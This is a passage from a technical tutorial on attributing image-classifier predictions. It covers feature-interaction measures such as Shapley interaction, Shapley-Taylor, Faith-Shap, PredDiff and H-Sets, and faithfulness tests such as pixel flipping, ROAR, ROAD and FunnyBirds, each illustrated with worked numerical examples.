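Some interactions appear on every scale. Adding head B leaves the logit unchanged when head A is visible but raises it when A is hidden. Stretching or compressing the scale can't turn "no change" into a change, so the heads will be redundant on any score that always rises with the logit. The same reasoning applies to the synergy between A and C. A feature that raises the score in one context and lowers it in another also interacts on every scale. These interactions are the safest to report. If a feature adds 3 points in one context and 2 in another,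 the interaction might disappear on a different scale.

### The choice of replacement

In the earlier example of two pixels that always match, the network's score is 2·x₁. The interaction between the pixels is 0 if removed pixels are replaced with zeros or by marginal sampling. With conditional sampling it is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, because removing either pixel alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 1. This redundancy comes from the data, since the network uses only x₁.

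*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) makes a related point about the Shapley-Taylor index, one of the averages described below. With marginal sampling, but not with conditional sampling, the index satisfies an axiom under which a feature the function doesn't use gets zero. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, likewise treat the replacement and the masking scheme as modelling decisions that define what is measured.

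Missingness bias can also produce false interactions. Suppose that covering any one patch of grass, or any two, lowers the logit by 1 because the mask disturbs the network. Two irrelevant patches then appear to have a synergy of 1. If the damage grew faster than the number of masks, the same patches would look redundant. Measuring interactions between some pairs of background patches of the same size shows how large these false interactions are.

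Random replacements also add noise. If each of the three averages (without i, without j and without both) has an independent standard error of 0.1, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.17. An interaction is often smaller than the score drops used to calculate it, so measuring it takes more samples.

### The choice of context

Suppose a dog's head, body and tail are in view, and the logit is 6 if at least two of them are visible and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this with two ReLUs:

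6·ReLU(h + b + t − 1) − 6·ReLU(h + b + t − 2).

With the tail hidden, the interaction between head and body is 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6, because the network needs both. With the tail visible, it is 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6, because either is enough. The same pair is therefore synergistic when the tail is hidden and redundant when it is visible, as in the full image.

This complication doesn't arise for the two dogs. The interaction between A and B is −4 whether or not C is visible, because no dividend involves all three parts.

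### Three ways to average over contexts

Interaction indices average over contexts, much as the Shapley value does for single features. But the properties that single out the Shapley value don't single out one index for pairs, as Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain. Each index therefore adds a further requirement:

- The Shapley interaction index requires the interaction of i and j to equal the Shapley value of i with j always present, minus its value with j always absent.
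- The Shapley-Taylor index gives each single feature its effect on an otherwise empty image. All interactions among three or more features then go to the pairs.
- Faith-Shap uses the same weighted regression as KernelSHAP, but with a number for each pair as well as each feature. It looks for the numbers that best predict the scores of partly masked images.

The formulas differ in how they weight the contexts and how they split the dividends of larger groups. In the table, c is the dividend of a group of three or four features.

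| | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts with most weight | Every size has equal weight | Few features visible | About half visible |
| A pair's share of a three-way term | c/2 | c/3 | c/2 |
| A pair's share of a four-way term | c/3 | c/6 | 3c/10 |
| Head and body in the two-out-of-three example | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Features and pairs add up to the full score | No | Yes | Yes |

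If no group larger than a pair has a dividend, all three indices give the same interactions. For the two dogs, each gives −4, 2 and 0.

In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) criticise the Shapley interaction index using a majority vote, which with three features is the two-out-of-three example. They consider the index's value of 0 unexpected for a function that is all about interaction. But the 0 is the average of 6, the interaction with the tail hidden, and −6, the interaction with it visible. The Shapley-Taylor index is 2 because it gives two thirds of the weight to the context with the tail hidden. A reader couldn't tell from either index that the interaction changes sign.

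Their other criticism is that the Shapley interaction index inflates joint effects. For the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃, it gives each of the three pairs c/2, a total of 1.5c, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3. One can make the total come out right by subtracting half of each interaction from the Shapley values of its two features, but then each feature's own effect becomes 1 − c/6 instead of 1. (The paper has 1 − c/3, which doesn't follow from its own formula.)

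Tsai and colleagues reply with an example that Shapley-Taylor handles badly. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and each pair subtracts p because its members might not cooperate. With p = 0.1, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the payoff rule. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, because one person alone earns nothing, and therefore gives each pair +0.1. With p = 0.2, it gives 0 to every person and every pair, although a team of five would earn 3. The payoff departs from the rule only when one person works alone, but Shapley-Taylor depends heavily on the payoffs of such small groups.

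This is a serious weakness for images, because Shapley-Taylor's single-feature values come from photographs in which only one patch is visible, where a convolutional network is least reliable. All three indices also give little weight to the full image. With 196 patches, the context in which every patch outside the pair is visible has a weight of 0.5% in the Shapley interaction index, 0.016% in Faith-Shap and 0.005% in Shapley-Taylor. The single and joint drops are a better measure of how two patches interact in the unmasked photograph.

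Measuring interactions only between pairs of features can also lose information. Enouen and Liu prove that Faith-Shap scores for groups of up to k features are enough to answer every question about a class of models only if those models have no interactions among more than k features. Otherwise, Faith-Shap mixes the larger interactions into the scores for smaller groups, just as Shapley values mix pair interactions into the scores for single features.

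### PredDiff's joint effect

Blücher and colleagues extended prediction difference analysis to measure interactions between any two groups of features in the context of the full image. They split the joint drop into three parts:

drop for both = main effect of i + main effect of j + joint effect.

For the dogs' heads, this is 6 = 2 + 0 + 4. The joint effect has the opposite sign to the interaction defined above, so redundancy is positive here. They also define a "shielded" joint effect with the usual sign, and shielded main effects, which measure the effect of removing one feature when the other is already removed. The shielded main effects are 6 for A and 4 for B, and the shielded joint effect is −4, so the total is again 6.

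Their sampling method removes the false interaction between matching pixels. For all three removals, it draws the replacements using only the features outside the pair. The replacement for x₁ therefore doesn't depend on x₂, and the drops for x₁, x₂ and both are 1, 0 and 1. The interaction is 0, which is correct for a network that doesn't use x₂. The drawback is that the network is given some images in which the pixels differ, which never happens in the data.

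One argument for treating classification separately is that a classifier's probabilities already reflect how features occur together in the data. On this view, two features don't interact if they are independent within each class, given the rest of the image, so an interaction measure should give zero for them.

An example shows why this is hard to achieve. Suppose half of all pictures show dogs, and each of two features appears in 80% of dog pictures and 20% of the others, independently within each class. The probability of "dog" is 0.941 if both features are present, 0.8 if one is present and the other is unknown, and 0.5 if both are unknown. In log₂ p, the interaction is −0.09 + 0.32 + 0.32 − 1 = −0.44. This number reflects only that each feature is more likely to be present when the other is.

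Blücher and colleagues' remedy is to draw the two replacements independently. They sample two complete fills and combine the first feature from one with the second feature from the other. They acknowledge that this makes the images slightly unrealistic and introduces an error, which they expect to be minor. In the example, their method gives an interaction of −0.14, so it removes about two thirds of the false effect. With log-odds, the same samples would give 1.27, which supports their preference for log₂ p. (Exact conditional averages would give a log-odds interaction of 0 here, but in general only when there are two classes.)

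Measuring joint effects also addresses the old objection that removing features one at a time misses redundant ones. Suppose a score is 1 if at least one of two features is 1, and 0 otherwise. Both features are 1 in this input, and in the data each is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. The main effects are 0, but the joint effect is 1/4, the whole drop from removing both.

### Second derivatives

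Gradients can also be used to measure interactions. The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, measures how the slope for one feature changes as the other changes. If f is smooth, integrating this derivative over all combinations of the two features' values between their replacements and their actual values gives exactly the interaction defined by removal.

The logits of a ReLU network, however, are piecewise linear, so every second derivative is zero within each linear piece. All the interaction comes from the boundaries between pieces, and a derivative computed at a particular image will almost never fall exactly on a boundary. For example, the term 2·ReLU(A + C − 1) has an interaction of 2, but its second derivative is zero everywhere except where A + C equals exactly 1.

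Researchers therefore replace the ReLU with a smooth curve. A common one is SoftPlus, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, which approaches the ReLU as β grows. The choice of β involves a trade-off, shown here for the same term:

| | Interaction by removal | Second derivative at the full image |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 0 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 1.72 | 0.0009 |
| SoftPlus, β = 1 | 0.48 | 0.39 |

A sharp curve keeps the network close to the original but makes the derivative at the image nearly zero, while a soft curve gives a usable derivative, but of a noticeably different network. Switching to probabilities also makes the second derivatives non-zero, but that curvature comes from the softmax.

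Integrated Hessians, the method of *Explaining Explanations*, uses the Hessian (the table of all second derivatives) along the whole path from the starting image, rather than at a single point. It applies integrated gradients twice, first to the score and then to each feature's attribution. The result still isn't the same as the interaction measured by removal. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), starting from (0, 0), the first step gives x₁ the attribution x₁x₂/2. The second step splits that attribution, which is 1/2 at (1, 1), equally between the two features, so x₂ gets 1/4. Counting the pair in both orders gives an interaction of 1/2, while removal gives 1. Integrated Hessians assigns the other 1/2 to the features' own effects.

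### H-Sets and the exclusion of redundancy

Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, use second derivatives only to find groups of interacting pixels, and then score the groups by another method:

1. Divide the image into segments with the Segment Anything Model, and start from the pixel that has the highest integrated gradient in a segment.
2. Calculate the second derivatives between that pixel and all the others. Add the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold of 0.5.
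3. Repeat from the newly added pixels until the group has 2,000 members (3,000 for bird photographs).
4. Do the same in other segments until there are five groups.
5. Score each group by taking random subsets of it, averaging the absolute slope in each subset's direction along the path from a starting image, and adding up the results.

Calculating interactions for one pixel at a time avoids computing the whole Hessian, which would cover about 11 billion pairs of input values for a 224×224 colour image. Mehrotra and colleagues found that SoftPlus produced noisy interactions, so they chose another approximation. The formula they print gives values between 0 and 1, so it can approximate only the ReLU's slope. It also jumps from 1 to 0 at z = 0.

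The scores satisfy four axioms from game theory. No group has a negative score, the empty group scores zero, a group scores at least as much as any of its subsets, and two separate groups together score at least as much as the sum of their scores. The last axiom, superadditivity, rules out redundancy. For the dogs' heads, v(A) = 4 and v(B) = 4, so the axiom requires v(A and B) to be at least 8, but the network's score is 4. A measure that obeys the axiom therefore can't represent the network's scores. Non-negativity and monotonicity also rule out features that lower the score.

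The one-sentence proof of these axioms relies on the game being positive, but the axioms actually hold because of the absolute value in step 5. It makes a group's score a sum of non-negative numbers, one for each subset of the group, so enlarging the group cannot lower its score.

The function min(1, a + b) is saturated when both inputs equal 1. With a starting image of zeros, measuring the interaction by removal gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, which indicates redundancy. The H-Sets formula, summed over every subset, gives 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 1.71 for the pair. The pair scores 0.71 more than its members combined, so the redundant inputs appear synergistic. The 1.71 also exceeds the total change in the score, which is 1, although the paper claims that the scores can't add up to more than that change.

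Step 2 also excludes redundancy, because it accepts only second derivatives above a positive threshold. A smoothed maximum has a negative mixed derivative, so H-Sets would never group the two dogs' heads for being interchangeable.

The method produces good maps by the paper's main test, ROAD, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much accuracy falls. The scores below are for 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, and higher is better. Archipelago and MoXI are two other interaction methods, described below.

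| Network | Integrated gradients | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ResNet101 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

But the test measures which pixels matter, so a method could do well on it while getting every interaction wrong. Other results in the paper suggest that the Hessian may not contribute much to the scores. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high integrated gradients lowered the ResNet101 score from 0.26 to 0.17, below the score for plain integrated gradients. On MobileNetV3, the scores stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the threshold for second derivatives rose from 0.1 to 0.8. Mehrotra and colleagues see this as robustness, but it could also mean that the size of the second derivatives has little effect.

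### The number of runs, and some shortcuts

Suppose an image has 196 patches. Measuring the score drop for each patch and the interaction between each pair in the full image takes 19,307 runs: one with nothing removed, 196 with one patch removed and 19,110 with two removed. At 400 runs per second, that is about 48 seconds. Adding every group of three takes another 1.24 million runs, or about 51 minutes. Measuring every subset would take about 10⁵⁹ runs.

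Finding only what interacts with one particular patch takes far fewer runs. Testing that patch with each of the other 195 takes 392 runs, including the single removals. Blücher and colleagues do this for the patches with the largest single drops. This can miss perfectly redundant patches, because their single drops are zero.

Archipelago, which Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu introduced in 2020, uses segments to reduce the number of features. It tests each pair of segments twice, once with all the other segments visible and once with all of them hidden. It then merges interacting pairs into larger groups and gives each group one score. For 50 segments, this takes about 2,550 runs. Archipelago would find the interaction between head and body in the two-out-of-three example, but it can miss an interaction that appears only when some but not all of the other segments are visible.

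MoXI builds up an image or takes it apart one patch at a time, choosing each patch for its effect together with those already chosen. Mehrotra and colleagues say that the computation it needs grows quadratically with the number of patches instead of exponentially. If each step tries every remaining patch, an image with 196 patches needs at most 196 + 195 + … + 1 = 19,306 model runs.

Choosing one patch at a time can miss a pair whose removal would lower the logit much further. In the example with two dogs, removing A or C first lowers the logit equally, from 6 to 4. If the program picks A, removing B next brings the logit to 0. If it picks C, removing either head next leaves the logit at 4. Building up an image one patch at a time has a similar problem with synergy, because two patches that raise the logit only when both are present each look useless at the first step.

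Sparse recovery assumes that most Harsanyi dividends are zero or close to it, and often that the rest involve small groups of features. If only a hundred dividends matter, a program may be able to find them from the scores of a limited number of well-chosen masked images, without testing every group.

Heidari and Rabusseau assume instead that distant features affect each other mainly through the features between them. They train a small model to approximate the network on masked inputs, then calculate all the interaction indices from that model without running the network again. With as few as 50 runs of the network, the resulting Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. Those tests used molecules, whose atoms form a natural graph. Heidari and Rabusseau warn that dense long-range interactions may require a larger model, and a convolutional network that compares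 distant parts of a photograph might well have such interactions.

### Evidence from real networks

An experiment by Enouen and Liu gives an idea of how much interactions matter in images. They fine-tuned ResNet-50 to recognise 200 bird species, then trained versions that could only add up separate contributions from single patches or small blocks of neighbouring patches.

| Model | Accuracy, 200 species | Accuracy, 37 families |
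|---|---|---|
| Full ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 81.8% |
| Single patches | 33.2% | 53.7% |
| Blocks of 2×2 patches | 45.8% | 66.3% |
| Blocks of 3×3 patches | 46.8% | 66.8% |

Allowing interactions within 2×2 blocks recovered about 13 percentage points in both tasks, but larger blocks added almost nothing. Enouen and Liu conclude that matching the full network requires long-range or higher-order interactions, though they acknowledge that a better design might narrow the gap. The experiment compares separately trained models, so it shows that interactions help with the task but doesn't identify the interactions in a particular ResNet-50.

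Blücher and colleagues measured interactions directly in a VGG16 fine-tuned on bird photographs. They divided five randomly selected images into segments and calculated joint effects for the three segments whose removal lowered the prediction score most and for three random ones. The strongest interactions were between segments that were individually important, and some of these lay far apart. Random segments interacted only weakly. Five images, examined by eye with one kind of replacement, aren't enough to establish how common this pattern is, but the long-range interactions fit Enouen and Liu's explanation.

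Convolutional networks for text also show measurable interactions. Dhamdhere and colleagues studied a network that rates film reviews, using integrated gradients to pick out the influential words and then applying the Shapley-Taylor index. In a sentence saying that fans "won't be disappointed", an interaction that captured the negation made up 0.778 of the total change in the score.

Quanshi Zhang, who also worked on the decision trees for object parts described earlier, and his group argue that a small number of interactions accounts for most of a trained network's output on a given input. If so, sparse recovery should work well, and a short list of interactions could describe a prediction almost completely.

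Whether the list is short depends partly on what counts as one interaction. Suppose a max-pooling window covers nine patches and outputs 4 if at least one of them contains a dog's head, and 0 otherwise. This single rule becomes 511 Harsanyi dividends, one for every non-empty group of patches, each equal to 4 or −4. These dividends are least compact when features are redundant, which is common with max pooling. Enouen and Liu's results suggest that a short list of small, local groups would miss a lot, but they don't refute the claim, since a few interactions could each involve many distant patches. Such a list can be checked directly for one image by fitting it on some masked versions and measuring how well it predicts the network's scores on others.

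## Testing whether measured importances are right

If covering a dog's head with a grey patch lowers the logit by 2, that is a direct measurement of the patch's effect. The drop may not be similar if the head is removed in some other way. Estimates that don't come from removing one feature at a time, such as gradient maps and Shapley values, also need a faithfulness test, which compares them with what the network does when features are missing.

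Nearly all faithfulness tests are somewhat circular, because they remove features and must replace them with something, and that replacement is open to the same doubts as any other. If grey squares disrupt the network's output, they will do so during the test too, and an attribution may score well by predicting that disruption. The true importances are not available for comparison. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who already knew them would not need to estimate them.

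### Pixel flipping

The most common test is pixel flipping, also known as incremental deletion. The procedure, which *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) describes in much the same way, is:

1. Rank the pixels or patches of an image by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked one, for example with zero or a random value, and run the network.
3. Replace the next one as well, and continue down the ranking.
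4. Plot the score against the share of the image removed, and take the average height of this deletion curve.

A good ranking should make the score fall early, so a lower average is better. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) also removes the least relevant regions first, which should keep the score high for as long as possible, and measures the area between the two curves. It describes this area as an indicator of the quality of the attribution, the network's scoring function and the replacement, so comparing attributions alone requires keeping the network and the replacement fixed.

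An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first. If the blank image uses the same replacement values as deletion, the curve passes through the same images as deleting the least relevant pixels first, but in reverse order, so the average score is the same.

Pixel flipping can reject a perfectly measured score drop. In the two-dog example, the single drops for the first head A, the second head B and the body C were 2, 0 and 2, and the Shapley values were 3, 2 and 1. Removing the parts in the order each list suggests gives:

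| Ranking | Order of removal | Logit after 0, 1, 2 and 3 removals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | A, B, C | 6, 4, 0, 0 | 2.50 |
| Single drops | A, C, B or C, A, B | 6, 4, 4, 0 | 3.50 |
| Random (mean of all six orders) | | 6, 4.67, 2.67, 0 | 3.33 |

The single drops are exactly right, but ranking features by them does worse than a random order in pixel flipping. Pixel flipping tests how well a ranking predicts the effect of removing many features together, and single drops don't account for the spare head. A poor result is therefore a reason to doubt a ranking for that purpose, but the measured drops can still be correct.

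### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues tested how much of the fall in a deletion curve comes from lost information. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. When they trained new networks on images altered in the same way, accuracy was 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore still held most of the information needed, and the original network had failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

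Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. In every training and test image, they replace the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure that network's accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method. They tested 18 methods at five removal levels on three datasets, training five networks for each combination.

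The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random choice of pixels, and no better than a simple edge filter, which doesn't use the network. Averaging over noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help, but squaring the gradients before averaging them helped a lot. The squared version tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. This may partly explain its success, since a retrained network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels.

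ROAR assumes that the old network was using whatever information a new network can no longer learn after features are removed. Hooker and colleagues defend this assumption with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 features carried a signal about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which removes the 12 uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but when they retrained the network, it didn't fall until they started removing the informative features. They count this as a success for ROAR.

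However, the features also shared a random disturbance about ten times as large as the signal, and a linear model can use the uninformative features to subtract that disturbance. The original model probably did so, in which case removing those features did harm its predictions. ROAR measures which features hold information that a new model can't find elsewhere, whereas a score drop shows what one trained network uses.

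A retrained network can differ more from the original when features are redundant. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is removed. If dogs' heads are removed from every training picture, the retrained network can learn to recognise dogs by their tails, even if the original ignored tails.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining has another weakness, which *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions briefly: the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this with information theory. They split the class information in an altered image into three terms:

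information in the altered image = information from the visible pixels + information in the mask − mask information that the altered image doesn't reveal.

The first term on the right is what ROAR should measure. Suppose there are two equally likely classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right", and an attribution correctly marks the object. Removing the marked pixels leaves only background, so the first term is 0. The mask's position reveals the class, so the second term is 1 bit. If the fill is black, the mask's position is visible, so the third term is 0 and the total is 1 bit. A retrained network would still be right every time, and ROAR would give a perfect attribution the worst possible score. If the fill blended in completely, the third term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, as it should be.

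Rong and colleagues found that masks made from attribution maps reveal a lot about an image's class. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, using only the black-and-white masks and no pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. A small network could also identify, with almost no errors, which pixels had been filled with a fixed colour.

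Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the filled-in pixels harder to spot. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. Adjacent missing pixels depend on each other's values, so the program solves their equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to recognise the averages.

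The new fill made different versions of the test agree much better. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods under each version and calculated rank correlations:

| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
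| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD (remove and debias) leaves it out. This is the test that H-Sets did well on. Evaluating one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

Agreement between tests does not prove them right, because they can share an error. The comparison was also fairly narrow, since all eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or Guided Backpropagation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in both ROAR and ROAD, so the smoothness of an attribution map can affect its result. If the mask covers a large region, averaging neighbouring pixels produces a smooth patch, which is itself unusual in a photograph.

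### Forty settings, many winners

Pixel flipping requires several choices that have nothing to do with the attributions. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ranked the same attribution methods under 40 combinations of these choices, using 100 ImageNet photographs. The combinations covered five replacements, four region sizes and two differently trained versions of ResNet-50. The replacements ranged from the mean colour to inpainting with a diffusion model.

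Blücher and colleagues found 17 different rankings of the methods when they removed the most influential regions first, and 23 when they removed the least influential first. In one comparison of three methods, they removed the most influential regions first, and integrated gradients ranked best when they filled the gaps from other photographs but worst when they used diffusion inpainting. When they removed the least influential regions first, it ranked worst with the photographs and best with inpainting. They warn that someone could promote almost any method by choosing the settings in which it wins, and that studies usually report only one setting.

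They trace much of the disagreement to the score the network gives when regions are removed in random order. Let R be the average probability of the original class during this random removal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, removing the most influential regions first can improve on random order by at most R, and removing the least influential first can improve on it by at most 1 − R.

If a harsh replacement makes the probability drop quickly, R might be 0.2. Removing the most influential regions first can then improve on chance by at most 0.2, and small random differences may decide the ranking. Removing the least influential regions first can improve on chance by up to 0.8. With a gentle replacement and an R of 0.7, these limits are 0.7 and 0.3. In the experiment, the choice of replacement affected R more than the size or shape of the regions or the choice of network did.

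Their solution, the symmetric relevance gain, uses both orders:

gain = average score, least influential first − average score, most influential first.

This is the area between the two curves from the 2015 paper. R cancels out, a random ranking scores 0 on average, and the highest possible value is 1 for any replacement. The 40 settings now produced only 7 different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods near the bottom of the ranking. For layer-wise relevance propagation, the variance of the result across settings was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided measures.

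In a final comparison with 25 regions per image, Shapley values scored 0.40 to 0.47, depending on whether they replaced removed regions the same way as the test. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.35, PredDiff 0.33, the plain gradient 0.25 and integrated gradients 0.23. PredDiff removes one region at a time, so its lower score fits the two-dog example, where the symmetric gain is 1 for the Shapley values and either 0.5 or −0.5 for the single drops, depending on which of the tied parts A and C goes first. The symmetric gain makes pixel flipping more consistent, but it still tests what happens when many features are removed.

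In *Evaluate with the Inverse* (AAAI 2025), Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne extend the subtraction to other quality measures. They reverse the ranking, so the feature with the highest attribution gets the lowest and so on, and subtract the reversed version's quality from the original's. For pixel flipping, this is the same calculation as the symmetric gain.

The usual alternative is to compare an attribution with a random one, but a single random ranking may be unusually good or bad. Eiras-Franco and colleagues evaluated every possible ranking on two small tabular datasets, up to 3,628,800 per input. Subtracting the inverse ranking's score kept about 85% of pairs in the right order on one of the datasets. Matching this took more than six random rankings and several times as much computation. The subtraction shows whether a ranking is better than average under a given test, but it can't fix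 a test that uses a misleading replacement.

### Repainting the image as another class

The Stable Diffusion test described earlier, from *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (April 2025), repaints a growing number of the highest-ranked patches as the network's second choice of class. An attribution gets credit at a given step only if the prediction changes to that second class. A change to "jigsaw puzzle" gets no credit, although an ordinary deletion test would count it as a success.

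If the prediction changes as intended, the program makes a new attribution map for the second class. The credit is the share of the new map's top pixels that lie either in the repainted area or where the original map already showed evidence for the second class. This step is meant to confirm that the repainting caused the change, but it uses the attribution method being tested, so a consistent error in the method could increase its credit.

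On three convolutional networks, the new test separated attribution methods from random maps better than the older tests did. For ResNet-50, the average distance from the random map, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 with the new test, 0.43 with blurring, 0.26 with deletion and 0.22 with the mean colour. The older tests ranked SmoothGrad first on these networks, while the new one ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad first. SmoothGrad's maps are scattered across the image, so it may have scored well on the older tests because scattered holes damage a network.

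When the tests disagreed, people in a study with 22 participants and 656 responses overwhelmingly preferred the maps that the new test ranked first. But people can judge only whether a map looks sensible. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, the right map would highlight the snow and look wrong to most people.

### Birds with missing parts

Computer graphics make it possible to remove a feature without covering it. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth created 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. To remove the beak, they rendered the scene again without one, which left no hole to fill.

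A beakless bird could still be an unfamiliar input, so the 50,000 training images include birds with missing parts. Such a bird may fit several species, and the training labels then give each of them an equal probability. For each of 500 test images, Hesse and colleagues remove one part at a time, measure the change in the logit, and compare it with the attribution for that part. Their score is

1/2 + (average rank correlation)/2,

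so 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means that the two always rank the parts in the same order.

The attributions did poorly. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 0.587 and Grad-CAM scored 0.555, which correspond to correlations of only 0.17 and 0.11. Hesse and colleagues conclude that the methods they examined often find the important areas but can't reliably measure how important each one is.

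FunnyBirds solves the replacement problem, but its parts are still redundant. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species. For a randomly chosen species, the chance that another differs from it only in the tail is about 14%, and lower for the other parts. An ideal classifier could therefore usually identify the bird from any four parts, and its predicted probability would barely drop when the fifth was removed. As with conditional sampling, a small drop may mean only that the other parts are enough to identify the bird.

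The birds are also much simpler than photographs, and the results apply to networks trained on the birds. The test can show that an attribution method fails under good conditions, but a method that passes may still fail on photographs.

### Training on one missing patch

In later work, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, bring the same idea to real photographs. Their in-domain single deletion score works as follows:

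1. Divide every image into 16 equal patches.
2. Continue training the network for 30 rounds on ImageNet, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images.
3. On each test image, delete each patch in turn and record the drop in the logit of the correct class.
4. Add up the attributions within each patch.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, and average it over all test images.

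The network has now been trained on images with one missing patch, so these images are no longer out of distribution. The position of the missing patch is random, so it can't reveal the class. Because only one patch is missing at a time, the test directly checks individual score drops, which pixel flipping doesn't do.

When Hesse and colleagues deleted the most damaging patch from each image, the original ResNet-50 was right 41.94% of the time and the retrained one 53.97%, although their accuracies on complete images differed by less than one percentage point. The extra training therefore prevented some of the damage from even a single missing patch. It also changed which attribution method scored best. The table compares four tests on ResNet-50, with the FunnyBirds scores converted to correlations. Higher is better in every column.

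| Attribution method | Pixel flipping | Single patches, original network | Single patches, retrained network | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.537 | 0.342 | 0.236 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients from random pixels | 0.198 | 0.261 | 0.255 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients from zeros | 0.162 | 0.208 | 0.196 | 0.17 |
| Gradient times input | 0.124 | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.224 | 0.090 | 0.049 | −0.04 |

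Grad-CAM is far ahead in pixel flipping but slightly behind once the network has adapted to missing patches. The best result for any method that works on an ordinary ResNet-50 is 0.255, so none is a good substitute for measuring the score drops.

BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797. It scores small pieces of the image separately and then combines the results with a linear classifier, so its features interact much less. This is close to the linear case, in which one number per feature gives every drop in score exactly. The simpler design reduced accuracy to 68.37%, compared with 76.92% for the ResNet-50.

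The rankings were stable. Changing the fill to random values or a blurred image gave rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96 with the original ranking, and different training runs gave at least 0.996. These figures come from networks trained separately on each fill, so the choice of fill could still matter a lot for a network that wasn't trained on it. With 64 patches instead of 16, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06, too close together to tell apart.

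The test has a more basic limit, since it treats the measured drops as the truth. Occlusion with the same patches and fill would score 1 by definition, so the test can't be used to check occlusion itself. It also doesn't account for the size of the drops or any joint effects. As with any retraining, the drops are measured on the retrained network, which is similar to the original but not identical. Hesse and colleagues found that the two networks' probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and a VGG-16.

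One way to check a measured importance is to retrain a copy of the network on images with missing patches, then compare how much each network's score drops when the same feature is removed. The extra training took about seven hours for ResNet-50. If the drops are similar, unfamiliarity with the mask probably didn't cause much of the original drop. If the copy's drop is much smaller, either the mask disturbed the original network or the copy has learned to rely on other features.

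### Reporting one score drop

No single test can certify a score drop, but a report can include enough measurements for readers to judge it. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Scale. Name the network, the class and the score (logit, log-odds or probability), and give the score before and after removal as well as the difference.
2. Region. Give the size, shape and position of the feature, and explain how you chose it. Choosing the region with the largest drop out of hundreds exaggerates the result.
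3. Replacement. Describe the fill exactly, including whether you applied zeros before or after subtracting the average colour.
4. Bias check. Run the class-frequency test described earlier with the same kind of mask, and report how far the frequencies shift and towards which classes.
5. Other replacements. Repeat the measurement with at least one fill of a different kind, such as inpainting if the first was grey, and report every result.
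6. Random regions. Cover background regions of the same size and shape in the same image. If the feature were no different from 19 such regions, its drop would be the largest of the 20 only one time in 20.
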